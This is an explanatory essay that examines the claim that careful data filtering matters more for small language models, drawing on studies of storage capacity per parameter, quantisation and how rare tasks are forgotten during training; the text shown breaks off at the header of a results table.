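# Why data quality matters more for small language models

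## The claim and the terms it uses

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its size is the number of its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. The largest models have about a trillion. Small ones, with roughly 15 million to 14 billion, need far less hardware, and some run on a phone. Many people who build small models think that choosing the training text carefully matters more the smaller the model is, because a small network has limited capacity and shouldn't use it on trivia.

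Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) states the argument plainly. The report introduced phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and compared its benchmark scores with those of models more than ten times its size. The researchers write that the result of a Premier League game on a particular day might be good training data for a frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable of its time. For a model as small as phi-3-mini, they want to remove such information "to leave more model capacity for 'reasoning'".

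Microsoft calls the aim behind this the "data optimal regime", in contrast to two older ways of training. In the compute-optimal regime, a builder divides a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more text to get the best model. In the over-train regime, the builder keeps the network small and trains it on much more text than that split would call for, because a small network is cheaper to run afterwards. Neither regime specifies what the text should contain. In the data-optimal regime, the builder starts with a fixed network size and looks for text that suits it. Microsoft filtered web pages by "educational level", aiming for the right amount of knowledge, and kept more of the pages that might help with reasoning.

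In a footnote, Microsoft qualifies this considerably, explaining that it uses "optimal" in an "aspirational sense" and doesn't imply that it found the provably best mixture for any size. When it trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same data, some benchmark scores rose much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than they had from 3.8 to 7 billion. Microsoft took this as a possible sign that the mixture didn't suit the largest model. That may be right, but the 7-billion-parameter model also had a different vocabulary, a modified architecture and 10% extra multilingual data, so the three models differ in more than size. Microsoft also compares the phi models with Meta's Llama-2 family, but the phi models differ in several ways, including learning from synthetic text written by other language models, so neither comparison isolates the effect of leaving out football results.

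Later builders repeat the argument, mostly without adding to its evidence. *SmolLM2* (Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the company Hugging Face, and says that small models must use their limited capacity for core knowledge and fundamental capabilities "rather than memorizing incidental facts". It cites the phi-3 report and *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which is about image classifiers that learn from wrongly labelled pictures. Larger networks did tend to cope better with the wrong labels, but a wrong label on a picture differs from a true but useless sentence. *MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which covers models of under a billion parameters, warns that noise in the data can "easily overwhelm their limited capacity".

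### What goes into a training run

Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The web text used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, when the network processes billions or trillions of tokens. At each one, it estimates how likely every token in its vocabulary is to come next, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The network learns both grammar and facts this way. Developers later tune the model to follow instructions, but the claim is about pretraining.

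The loss measures how badly the network predicts. For each token, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct one, then average over all T tokens:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(correct token)

A perfect prediction has a loss of zero. A model that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and a loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in twenty. Researchers can't compare two training sets by training a model on each and measuring its loss on its own set, because easy text gives a low loss however useful it is for training. They instead measure both models' loss on the same separate text, or test both on benchmark questions.

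An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Ben Allal and colleagues trained SmolLM2 on 11 trillion tokens, which was about two epochs of the text they had collected.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The usual estimate goes back to Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, derives the six. To make a prediction, the network uses each weight in two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations, or four more per weight, because the procedure must calculate how the loss depends on both the weights and the inputs to each layer. The estimate leaves out some of the operations in attention, the mechanism that relates the tokens of a passage to each other, but their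 number is usually small.

A language model's size alone doesn't determine how much compute its training takes. Microsoft trained phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² operations. SmolLM2 has less than half as many parameters, but training it on 11 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1.5 times as many.

Scaling research usually increases parameters and compute together. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced Chinchilla, concluded that when a model's size doubles, its training tokens should double too. This led to a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that this figure is best treated as an empirical calibration. At that ratio, the formula gives compute as 120 times the square of the parameter count, so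 a model ten times larger gets a hundred times the compute. If an experiment follows this rule and filtering matters less for the larger models, we can't tell from that result alone whether the extra parameters or the extra compute made the difference. The rule also fits small models poorly in practice, since SmolLM2 was trained on about 6,500 tokens per parameter.

Filtering means discarding documents before training, either by a fixed rule or by a quality score. The pool is the collection that a builder selects from, often Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) or a cleaned-up version of it. The keep rate is the share of the pool's tokens that survives filtering. A stricter filter has a lower keep rate, so it leaves less text to train on. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used a pool of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which a 10% keep rate leaves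 630 billion. A training run of 1.4 trillion tokens would go through those 630 billion more than twice.

### Three versions of the claim

People making this argument tend to confuse junk with incidental facts. Junk is text that carries nothing useful for the abilities being measured. An incidental fact is a specific, rarely useful piece of information from the web. A football result written in good English is an incidental fact, and whether it's also junk depends on the test. It doesn't help with a reasoning benchmark, but it could be the answer to a quiz question.

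The storage version of the claim is that junk data uses up a network's capacity, the amount of information its parameters can hold. Capacity is finite, so a network that has stored a list of random product codes has less left for useful facts. Training longer on the same mixture of data doesn't fix this, but using a larger network does, so this version of the claim depends on network size. We still need to check its two assumptions, that networks retain junk and that they are close enough to full for it to matter.

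On the training-steps version of the claim, junk takes up steps that could have been spent on useful text. If a builder has enough compute for 100 billion tokens and half the pool is junk, the network trains on 50 billion tokens of useful text, half of what a perfect filter would provide. This hurts even if the network never stores any of the junk, and training twice as long makes up for it. Small models are hurt more only insofar as they are trained with less compute, and SmolLM2 was trained with plenty.

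The distinction between these two isn't perfectly sharp. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) hypothesizes that updates from frequent tasks undo what a small network has just learned from a rare task before the rare task appears again. This would involve both the network's size and the order of its training.

The displacement version, which appears in the phi-3 passage, makes the strongest claim, that facts crowd out skills. The football result is clean text and the network learns it properly, but learning it leaves less capacity for reasoning. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) starts from the same idea. It argues that models store many facts that few texts mention and that their users don't need, and that ideally this capacity would serve reasoning and common sense. Rather than filtering out the rare facts, its method stores them in a separate bank of parameters.

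Displacement requires that facts take up capacity that skills need, and that training use the capacity for skills once those facts are removed. The second condition seems weaker, because a network that no longer has to store football results might store other trivia instead. An ordinary filter also can't remove a football result by itself. It removes the whole page, including the sentences about who did what and why the home side lost, some of which may teach a network to follow an argument.

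Microsoft concedes that phi-3-mini "does not have the capacity to store too much" factual knowledge, citing its weak performance on a trivia benchmark, and suggests connecting the model to a search engine. The weak score is weaker evidence of limited capacity than it seems, because one would also expect it from a model whose developers had removed trivia from its training data.

### What a researcher can measure

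As worded, the claim that data quality matters more for small models can't be tested, so researchers have turned it into at least three different measurements.

Some studies apply a single filter at several model sizes and compare a model trained on the filtered text with one trained on the pool. *DataRater* (2025), for example, trained one automatic filter for each dataset, using models of 400 million parameters, and then used it to select text for models of four sizes. The gain can be expressed as a lower loss, as extra benchmark points, or as a compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute one dataset needs than another to reach the same score. These units can give different results, because a weak model may need only a little more training to gain two points, while a strong one may need far more.

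Other researchers vary how strictly they filter and look for the keep rate that works best at each model size. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, researchers scored documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and kept the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens. They trained models over a thousandfold range of compute and fitted curves to find the best keep rate for each compute budget. Their main comparison assumes the compute-optimal model size for each budget, so it doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of compute. In a separate comparison of filters, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens and again on 1.4 trillion, which changes compute tenfold at a fixed size.

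Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, set cost aside and ask for the best result that a dataset can give at all. They define it as

L*(D) = the minimum, over M and N, of the loss of a model with M parameters after N training steps on dataset D

and compare L* for a pool with L* for filtered versions of the same pool. In practice they train networks of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for longer and longer, through many epochs, until the loss stops improving much or the compute runs out. Nobody can afford to do that with the whole web, so they work with random samples, the smallest of about 670 million tokens. Since the minimum runs over size as well as steps, L* is the wrong number for a builder whose model has to fit on a phone. That builder should fix M and let only N vary.

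These measurements can give different answers without any contradiction. Take some invented scores, in benchmark points gained over no filtering, for two models that each train for less than one epoch:

| Keep rate | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | +8 | +2 |
| 10% | +6 | +6 |
| 30% | +3 | +8 |

A team that tests only the 10% filter sees the same gain at both sizes and concludes that size makes no difference. A team that tests all three filters finds that the best keep rate is 3% for the small model and 30% for the large one, and can fairly say that small models need stricter filters. But each model gains 8 points from its best filter, so on these numbers careful selection doesn't matter more for the small model. If both models trained for many epochs, the large one might do best with no filter, because it could still learn from the full pool after it had stopped learning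 from the filtered text.

Testing the displacement version of the claim also requires separate scores for facts and skills. The Apple team's main benchmark average, for example, includes both TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and WinoGrande, a set of sentences that require common sense to work out who or what a blank refers to. If a filter lowered a model's score by five points on one and raised it by five on the other, the average would not change.

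## How much information fits in a network of a given size

The argument that small models need better data because they can store less depends on how much a network can store. If a network can store far more than the trivia in its training text, developers can leave the trivia in. Estimates of capacity range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Simple counting gives a ceiling, which *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), a paper on constructing layers that store facts, derives in a few lines. If a computer keeps each parameter in b bits, a network of P parameters has at most 2^(bP) different settings. There are V^K ways to assign one of V answers to each of K questions, and a network that can learn any of these assignments needs at least one setting for each, so

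b × P ≥ K × log₂ V

Most developers train with 16-bit numbers, so each parameter can store at most 16 bits. Real networks store far less. Measuring how much less requires an experiment on text that contains a known amount of information, which rules out web pages because nobody knows how many bits of knowledge they hold.

### Counting what a network knows about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, avoided this problem by using biographies of N imaginary people, a dataset they call bioS. A program picks each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists, with 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The biographies also give the city where each person works, but this adds no information because the employer determines it. Multiplying the number of options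 for each attribute gives S₀, the number of possible combinations, so each person's attributes contain log₂ S₀, or about 47.6 bits. The names come from a pool of N₀ = 160 million.

The program then writes each biography as six English sentences, choosing among 50 templates for each attribute and shuffling the order, so the network almost never meets the same paragraph twice. After training, the capacity ratio in bits per parameter is

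R = [N × log₂(N₀ / e^p₁) + N × log₂(S₀ / e^p₂)] / P

Here p₁ is the loss on a person's whole name and p₂ the loss on all of that person's attributes, each averaged over people. The losses use natural logarithms, so e^p₂ is roughly the number of equally likely attribute combinations remaining. A network that has learned nothing has e^p₂ = S₀ and a score of zero bits, while one that has learned every attribute has p₂ = 0 and the full 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge also counts, so narrowing a birth city from 200 candidates to two adds 6.6 of the possible 7.6 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test, gives this as the reason to prefer the measure to all-or-nothing scoring.

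The name is different because nothing in the text indicates whose biography comes next, so even a perfect network can only give each of the N people a probability of 1/N. Knowing which names from the pool are in the data therefore accounts for log₂(N₀/N) bits per person.

Both losses are sums over only the tokens that carry a name or a value. The usual average over all tokens would mislead here, because most of a biography consists of phrases like "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which are easy to learn and contain no information about the person. A network that predicts all the stock phrases perfectly and guesses every attribute at random has a summed loss of ln S₀, or about 33, on the attributes. The batch sizes and step counts of the larger runs imply biographies of about 85 tokens, so this network's average loss per token would be 0.39. A model that typically gave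 the right token a probability of two-thirds would have the same average, yet this network has learned nothing about any individual. Summing also makes the result independent of how the tokeniser splits up a date or a name, since the log probability of the whole is the sum of the log probabilities of its pieces.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 1 million to 0.5 billion parameters, modelled on OpenAI's GPT-2, on data about 10,000 to 10 million people. With 1,000 exposures per person, the peak amount stored was at least 2 bits per parameter, and no network exceeded 2.3. Every network that needed 1.8 bits per parameter or less to hold its whole dataset learned nearly all of it. With 100 exposures, the peak was at least 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. There is less evidence for the largest datasets, because at 1,000 exposures they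 tried only one network size for each dataset of 2 million people or more. Training on 10 million people took 64 GPUs eight and a half days.

The network can also use what it stores. After the researchers tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, it could answer questions about the other half. This ability depends on training with several differently worded biographies of each person. When each person had a single fixed biography, the network still stored close to 2 bits per parameter, but earlier work by the same researchers had found that networks trained this way can recite the biographies but answer almost no questions about them. The number of bits stored per parameter is therefore an upper limit on useful knowledge.

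Architecture had a fairly small effect on capacity. At 1,000 exposures, networks built like Meta's Llama or like Mistral also stored close to 2 bits per parameter. So did a GPT-2 without any MLP layers, the part of the network where researchers usually think facts are stored. At 100 exposures, GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as the Llama and Mistral designs, because they use a type of MLP that learns more slowly. A mixture-of-experts network, which has many alternative blocks and uses only a few for each token, stored 1.3 times less per parameter at 1,000 exposures, even though it used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

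In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) repeated the biography test at 100 exposures on newer designs. Adding a light layer that mixes neighbouring tokens raised capacity by 10 to 15%. Once every design had this layer, linear models, which replace standard attention with a method that needs less computation, stored about 40% more information than transformers. However, the transformers could follow chains of reasoning two to four times deeper.

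At 2 bits per parameter, a network with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits. Each person takes 47.6 bits for the attributes and a little over 5 for the name, about 53 in total, so the network can hold roughly 3.8 million people. At 1 bit per parameter it holds about half as many. Reaching 2 bits takes a lot of text, because 1,000 exposures to each of 3.8 million biographies come to about 320 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter. The compute-optimal rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter.

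For phi-3-mini's 3.8 billion parameters, the same arithmetic gives 7.6 billion bits and about 143 million people. The name pool contains only 160 million names, however, so the network would hold nearly everyone in the pool, and knowing which names occur would give almost no information. For each name to still give 5 bits, the pool would need about 6 billion names. Showing the network each of the 143 million people 1,000 times would take about 12 trillion tokens, nearly four times what Microsoft used for phi-3-mini. At 1 bit per parameter, the network would hold 72 million people, and showing it each of them 100 times would take only about 600 billion tokens.

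The Premier League plays 380 football matches a season. At a generous 20 bits per result, thirty seasons come to about 230,000 bits. Storing them at 2 bits per parameter would take 115,000 parameters, or 0.003% of phi-3-mini. No single kind of trivia takes up much space, so the storage argument depends on the number of such facts across the web.

Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate that a network of 7 billion parameters would hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The 14 billion figure is a reasonable extension of a trend that held over a 500-fold range of sizes. The comparison with Wikipedia and textbooks is a guess, because it assumes that those sources, which they put at 20.5 billion words, hold under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word on average.

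### Random tokens and the higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured capacity with meaningless data. They trained GPT-2-style networks of roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 tokens, with each token picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits.

*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) applies the same method to small add-on modules for language models and explains why random tokens help. A network can get better at predicting an ordinary training sentence either by storing the sentence or by learning the language, and nobody knows how many bits the sentence contains. Random strings share no patterns, so a network can get better at predicting them only by storing them.

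Morris and colleagues measured capacity by compression. If a network gives a string the probability p, a standard coding scheme can use the network to write that string in −log₂ p bits. If a 704-bit string can be written in 200 bits, the other 504 must be in the network's parameters. The researchers added up these savings over all the strings, repeated this with larger and larger datasets, and took the largest total as the network's capacity. Small datasets fitted completely, but beyond a certain size the total stopped growing and the network held less about each string. The maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for networks trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for those trained with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision increased capacity by only 9%. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network of one million parameters holds about 5,100 strings.

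They then turned to real web text, where they had to separate memorisation from generalisation. A network that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have seen the answer in training or may have worked it out. To tell these apart, they trained a reference model on much more text and counted only the improvement over it:

memorised bits = max(0, log₂ p(trained network) − log₂ p(reference model))

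General knowledge here means anything the reference model can predict as well as the small network can. This definition is sensible, but it makes the measured amount of memorisation depend on the reference model. With a better reference model, less of what the small network has learned counts as memorised.

Memorisation of real text first rose with the size of the dataset and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the network's capacity and improved once it exceeded it, an effect known as double descent. Morris and colleagues theorise that a network that can't store every passage has to learn patterns that passages share. A 20-million-parameter network trained past its capacity still stored some passages, and it stored those with the rarest words most fully. These were mostly fragments of Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew in a largely English dataset, and the network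 could reproduce one Japanese passage from a single starting token.

Language models on the market are all far past this point. At 3.6 bits per parameter, phi-3-mini could hold about 14 billion bits, but it was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.004 bits per token. If the double-descent result carries over, training a network on more text than it can hold is not a problem in itself, and may be what makes it learn general patterns. The foreign-language fragments suggest that such a network may still use some of its capacity on oddities.

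### Why the two figures differ

Morris and colleagues call their estimate slightly larger than Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of 2 bits, which they mistakenly describe as made "via quantization". Allen-Zhu and Li calculated that figure from the losses of 16-bit networks and tested quantisation separately.

The two methods count different things. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) applies both to the same 16-bit networks, trained on biographies, and the compression method gives estimates 1.55 to 2.13 times as high as the biography formula. The ratio of 3.6 to 2 is 1.8, which is within that range, so the choice of method could account for the whole gap.

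Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that the extra bits concern the people in the training data but lie outside the six scored attributes, though they haven't established what the bits are. Sentence templates, which the formula ignores, can't explain the excess, because the comparison was with unseen people whose biographies used the same templates, so the templates cancel out. Some of the excess may be an artefact. A network trained on one population makes confident wrong guesses about another, which makes the trained population look better remembered than it is.

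Both figures also depend on how long the network trains. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on random strings, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. For building a model that answers questions, 2 bits per parameter is the better guide because it is based on facts that a user can ask for.

### Networks with low-precision weights

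Developers often shrink a small model to fit on a phone through quantisation, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. Allen-Zhu and Li converted their trained 16-bit networks to 8 bits and lost almost no capacity. Converting to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight can hold up to 4 bits, so they suggested that the conversion caused the loss and that networks might do better if trained with low-precision weights from the start.

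In September 2026 Paudel and Sheshappanavar published a test of how the precision of a network's weights affects how much information it holds. They trained networks of about 2 million to 47 million parameters on biographies holding 2.25 bits per parameter, slightly more than a network can store. The lowest precision was ternary, where each weight takes one of three values and so holds at most 1.58 bits. With a standard schedule, which gradually reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), ternary networks had 36% of a 16-bit network's capacity at 2 million parameters but only 6% at 47 million. The larger ternary networks had stored more earlier in training and then lost it, which the researchers call knowledge collapse. They traced it to time spent training at intermediate learning rates. Keeping the rate high until the last tenth of training and then dropping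 it quickly prevented the collapse. With this schedule, ternary networks had about a quarter of the 16-bit capacity at every size from 9 million to 47 million parameters.

These are their results for a network of 27 million parameters, in stored bits per parameter:

| Precision of weights | Low-precision training, gradual schedule | Low-precision training, short final drop | Best conversion after 16-bit training |
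|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 | n/a |
| 8-bit | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| 4-bit | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.17 |
| 3-bit | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.00 |

"Knowledge collapse" seems too strong a name. When the researchers checked the collapsed networks token by token, the names, cities and birth years were about as well known as before. Only the birth month had changed, and the ternary networks had never learned it. Their predictions went from roughly even across the twelve months to confidently wrong. The capacity formula adds up losses, so a confident mistake cancels bits that the network still holds elsewhere. In one typical case the loss on the month rose from 2.6 to 7.2, which subtracts nearly 7 bits per person and is enough to explain the whole drop from 0.34 to 0.12 bits per parameter. The compression method detected no collapse at this size, and the researchers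 leave open how much knowledge the networks lost. The gap before any collapse does look solid, with a ternary network holding only a fifth to a quarter as much as a 16-bit one.

Memory is the limit on a phone, so we can divide these figures by the number of bits each weight occupies. With the short final drop, 4-bit training stores about 0.3 bits of knowledge per bit of memory, and 8-bit training about 0.2. (These ratios are approximate because the low-precision networks all kept their vocabulary tables at 4 bits.) For the same memory, a larger network trained in 4 bits should therefore store more knowledge than a smaller one in 8 bits. If the larger network is instead converted to 4 bits after training, it should store less, because the ratio falls to 0.04. However, all of these networks were full, and one with spare capacity might lose less in conversion. Paudel and Sheshappanavar cite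 other work in which language models converted to 3 bits remained usable on ordinary benchmarks.

### How far invented people stand in for web text

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) argues for using synthetic biographies. No fact in them can be inferred from another, so researchers can't mistake reasoning for recall. Researchers can also control how often each fact appears. Earlier work suggests that small networks trained on such data store and use facts in much the same way as large language models.

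Many facts on the web are partly predictable, so they take fewer bits to store than random ones. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) gives the example of a founding year, which takes about 9 bits once a network has learned that it probably falls between 1500 and 2025. Every person in bioS gets the same number of exposures, but on the web a few facts recur millions of times and a great many appear only a handful of times. Allen-Zhu and Li report no capacity for biographies alone below 100 exposures, so neither of their figures covers a fact that appears five times in training. Their main figures also come from text without junk, and mixing in junk biographies sharply reduces what the network stores about the useful ones.

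The paper also tested a dataset closer to real prose. A Llama 2 model wrote 40 versions of each biography, adding irrelevant details, which produced 22 gigabytes of text. Capacity stayed near 2 bits per parameter but dropped slightly, and the drop was larger for the smaller networks. The paper's explanation is that small networks may have more trouble making sense of varied English. The effect is modest and comes from a single experiment, but it suggests that messy text reduces capacity per parameter more in small networks, which the counting argument alone wouldn't predict.

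The format of a fact may matter too. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes a 35-million-parameter model that learned about 15,000 invented people from both biographies and question-and-answer pairs. The ordinary two-format model scored 18.8%, against 83.8% for the best set-up. The researchers attribute this to the two formats competing for capacity. But if these people carry about as much information as those in bioS, 15,000 of them need only 0.02 bits per parameter, a hundredth of what a network of this size should hold, so slow learning seems a more likely cause than a lack of capacity.

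Tests on real facts provide a partial check. Li wrote 1,400 questions, ranging from common knowledge to very obscure facts, and put them to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy. Among 100 models with known release dates, the date made no detectable difference, even though newer models do much better on reasoning tests than older ones of the same size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use at a time, which agrees with the biography experiments.

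This supports the idea that a model's size limits how many facts it can hold, but less firmly than the 91% suggests. Li dropped any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which builds some of the correlation into the test. Larger models also usually train on more text, so each rare fact appears more often in their training. Estimates of a model's size from its score can be off by a factor of three in either direction, so models of the same size can differ a good deal in how many facts they recall. The choice of training text could therefore still matter a good deal.

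## Which facts and skills a small network fails to keep

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower the average loss over all tokens, so storing a piece of information reduces that loss in proportion to how often the information helps. A network without room for everything therefore tends to lose information that is rarely useful, rather than a random sample of its training text.

Suppose a random fact takes b bits to store and appears once every M tokens. A network that has stored it reduces its loss by b bits at each appearance, or b/M bits per token on average. At 2 bits per parameter, the fact takes up b/2 parameters, so the average reduction is 2/M bits per token for each parameter used. Since b cancels out, the benefit per parameter depends on how often the fact appears and not on its length.

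General patterns reduce the loss much more than rare facts do because they help on so many tokens. Suppose a football result takes 20 bits and comes up once in 10 billion tokens, so storing it saves 0.000000002 bits per token. A grammatical pattern that also takes 20 bits, and saves a tenth of a bit on one token in a hundred, saves 0.001 bits per token, which is 500,000 times as much. By this estimate, a full network gives up a huge number of football results before it gives up any grammar. This is a problem for the displacement version of the claim, because a full network should already drop the trivia that Microsoft wanted to remove first. But training doesn't always find the network with the lowest loss, as with the small network that stored a few Japanese passages in full.

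Word frequencies have a long tail. Under Zipf's law, the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) puts α at about 0.94 for both a dataset of 2 million words and a web collection of 2.1 billion tokens. With that α, the 1,000 most common of the web collection's 50,257 distinct tokens make up about 58% of the text, and the rarest half make up about 8%.

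Enoch and Dohmatob then analyse a very simple network that guesses the next word from the current one. With unlimited space, it could keep a separate set of predictions for each word. Theirs has to pass everything through a layer of N numbers, with N smaller than the vocabulary. When the rest of the network fits the data as well as it can,

N = Σ pᵢ / (pᵢ + ν)

where pᵢ is the frequency of word i. Each term is the share of the possible improvement on word i that the network achieves, and ν is the value that makes the terms add up to N. A word nine times as frequent as ν gets 90% of its possible improvement, and a word a ninth as frequent gets 10%. A wider network has a lower ν, so it captures more of the tail. More text doesn't have this effect. It shrinks the part of the error that comes from having a limited sample, but the part that comes from the narrow layer remains. A real network should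 use its width better than this one, whose first layer is random and fixed.

### How frequent tasks overwrite rare ones

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, a team from Stanford, Harvard, MIT and the companies Goodfire and Anthropic worked out how a network comes to lose rare material during training. They start from the usual formula for a language model's loss after training on D tokens with N parameters:

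L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Training on unlimited text would remove the last term of the formula but not the middle one. If the formula holds that far, more training can close only part of the gap between a small model and a large one. The researchers note that it may not hold that far, and they treat this implication only as a reason to investigate further.

Their first experiments use a mixture of up to 32 artificial tasks, some frequent and some rare. In each one, a network has to predict certain outputs from random inputs, which requires it to represent several features of decreasing strength. All the tasks share one layer of N numbers. Networks of these sizes could learn any one of the tasks by itself, so if they fail to learn one, the reason is competition from the others. The researchers prove that the network with the lowest loss keeps the N features with the highest utility, where

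utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

In a hypothetical case with two tasks, each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task makes up 95% of the examples and the rare task 5%. A feature's utility is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the examples. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, and the rare task's strongest feature has 0.05. A network with room for four features uses them all for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with room for five also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

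The trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts. When the team trained six of them for a million steps instead of 100,000, the loss on the tasks that didn't fit stayed about the same as that of a network that always guesses the average.

To see what happens between appearances of a rare task, the team withheld it for up to 1,280 steps and then put all the missed examples into one batch. Every run contained the same number of rare examples, and only their spacing differed. After each combined batch, a narrow network briefly represented the rare task, then lost it as training on the frequent tasks resumed. A wide network kept some of what it had learned and built on it the next time. Longer gaps hurt networks of every width, but they hurt narrow ones much more.

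The team explains the forgetting with a model of a single neuron that two tasks share. G updates from the frequent task shrink the neuron's alignment with the rare task to about e^(−2ηG) of its previous value, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, a hundred updates leave 14%. A wide network avoids this because it learns the frequent tasks almost perfectly. Their remaining errors are then so small that the resulting updates barely change the rare task's features.

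This separates interference from exposure quite cleanly, but not fully from capacity. In the artificial setting, frequent tasks push out a rare feature when it has lower utility than the weakest frequent feature the network keeps, which is the same ranking as before. Interference is therefore better seen as how a capacity shortage takes effect during training than as a separate cause. The spacing result also means that the order of the training text matters, not only its contents.

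The same team then trained language models with 7 million to 4.7 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, mixed with examples of two invented tasks. They picked 100 random tokens and gave each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token indicates whether the first has a lower number than the second. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose number is the sum of the other two, with 100 subtracted if the sum reaches 100. A model can memorise the training examples, but it can only get unseen pairs right if it learns the hidden numbering. The team varied how often the examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, each of the 5,000 training examples appears only about once in 50,000 steps.

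Larger models learned rarer versions of both tasks. The way they did so differed with frequency:

- At 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task per batch, models of every size reached the same loss on it by the time they had reached a given loss on ordinary text. Here a larger model was only faster.
- At one example per batch, the smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, each at a different loss, while the larger ones went on learning it. The larger models were also ahead when the team compared runs with equal training compute.

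The second result matters more for small models because it suggests that below some frequency, a small network stops learning instead of just learning slowly. Bunching the examples also hurt, as models that got 100 examples every 100 batches ended up with a higher loss on the task than models that got one in every batch.

The team also checked for interference directly. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they measured the cosine similarity between the updates from ordinary text and the direction that would improve the task, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the similarity was almost exactly zero, so ordinary text hardly changed what the model had learned about the task. For the 29-million-parameter model, it averaged 0.10, with a spread nearly as large, which the researchers attributed to random collisions.

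The experiments didn't test whether a model of one or two billion parameters would learn rarer tasks if it trained for as long as commercial models do. The 29-million-parameter model got about 7,300 tokens per parameter, which is plenty, and still failed on the rare tasks. The 4.7-billion-parameter model got only about 45, against roughly 870 for phi-3-mini. The million-step runs suggest that longer training might not be enough, but those runs used artificial regression problems.

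If the finding carries over, it gives a reason to filter whether or not facts displace reasoning. The researchers suggest that showing a model more examples of a wanted task might be more efficient than making the model larger. A filter that removes half the pool doubles the frequency of everything left in it, including any remaining trivia. This could make some skills common enough for a small network to keep.

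### Where small models stop on a scale of obscurity

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy on rare facts rises with the logarithm of model size. Li reports that this relationship explains 98% of the variation in accuracy within one model family, BLOOM. In 2022, Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models memorise more of their training text and can memorise more of it before they start to overfit.

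Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200 by the size of model needed to answer them, using six reference models that range from Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smallest reference model can answer the questions in tier 1. The second-smallest can answer those in tier 2 but the smallest can't, and so on up to tier 7, which none of the six can answer. Tier 1 includes the capital of Norway, tier 2 the composer of the *Enigma Variations*, tier 3 the founding year of Hunan Normal University, tier 5 the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, and tier 7 the river that the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into.

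These are the percentages that some of the models scored:

| Model | Parameters | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
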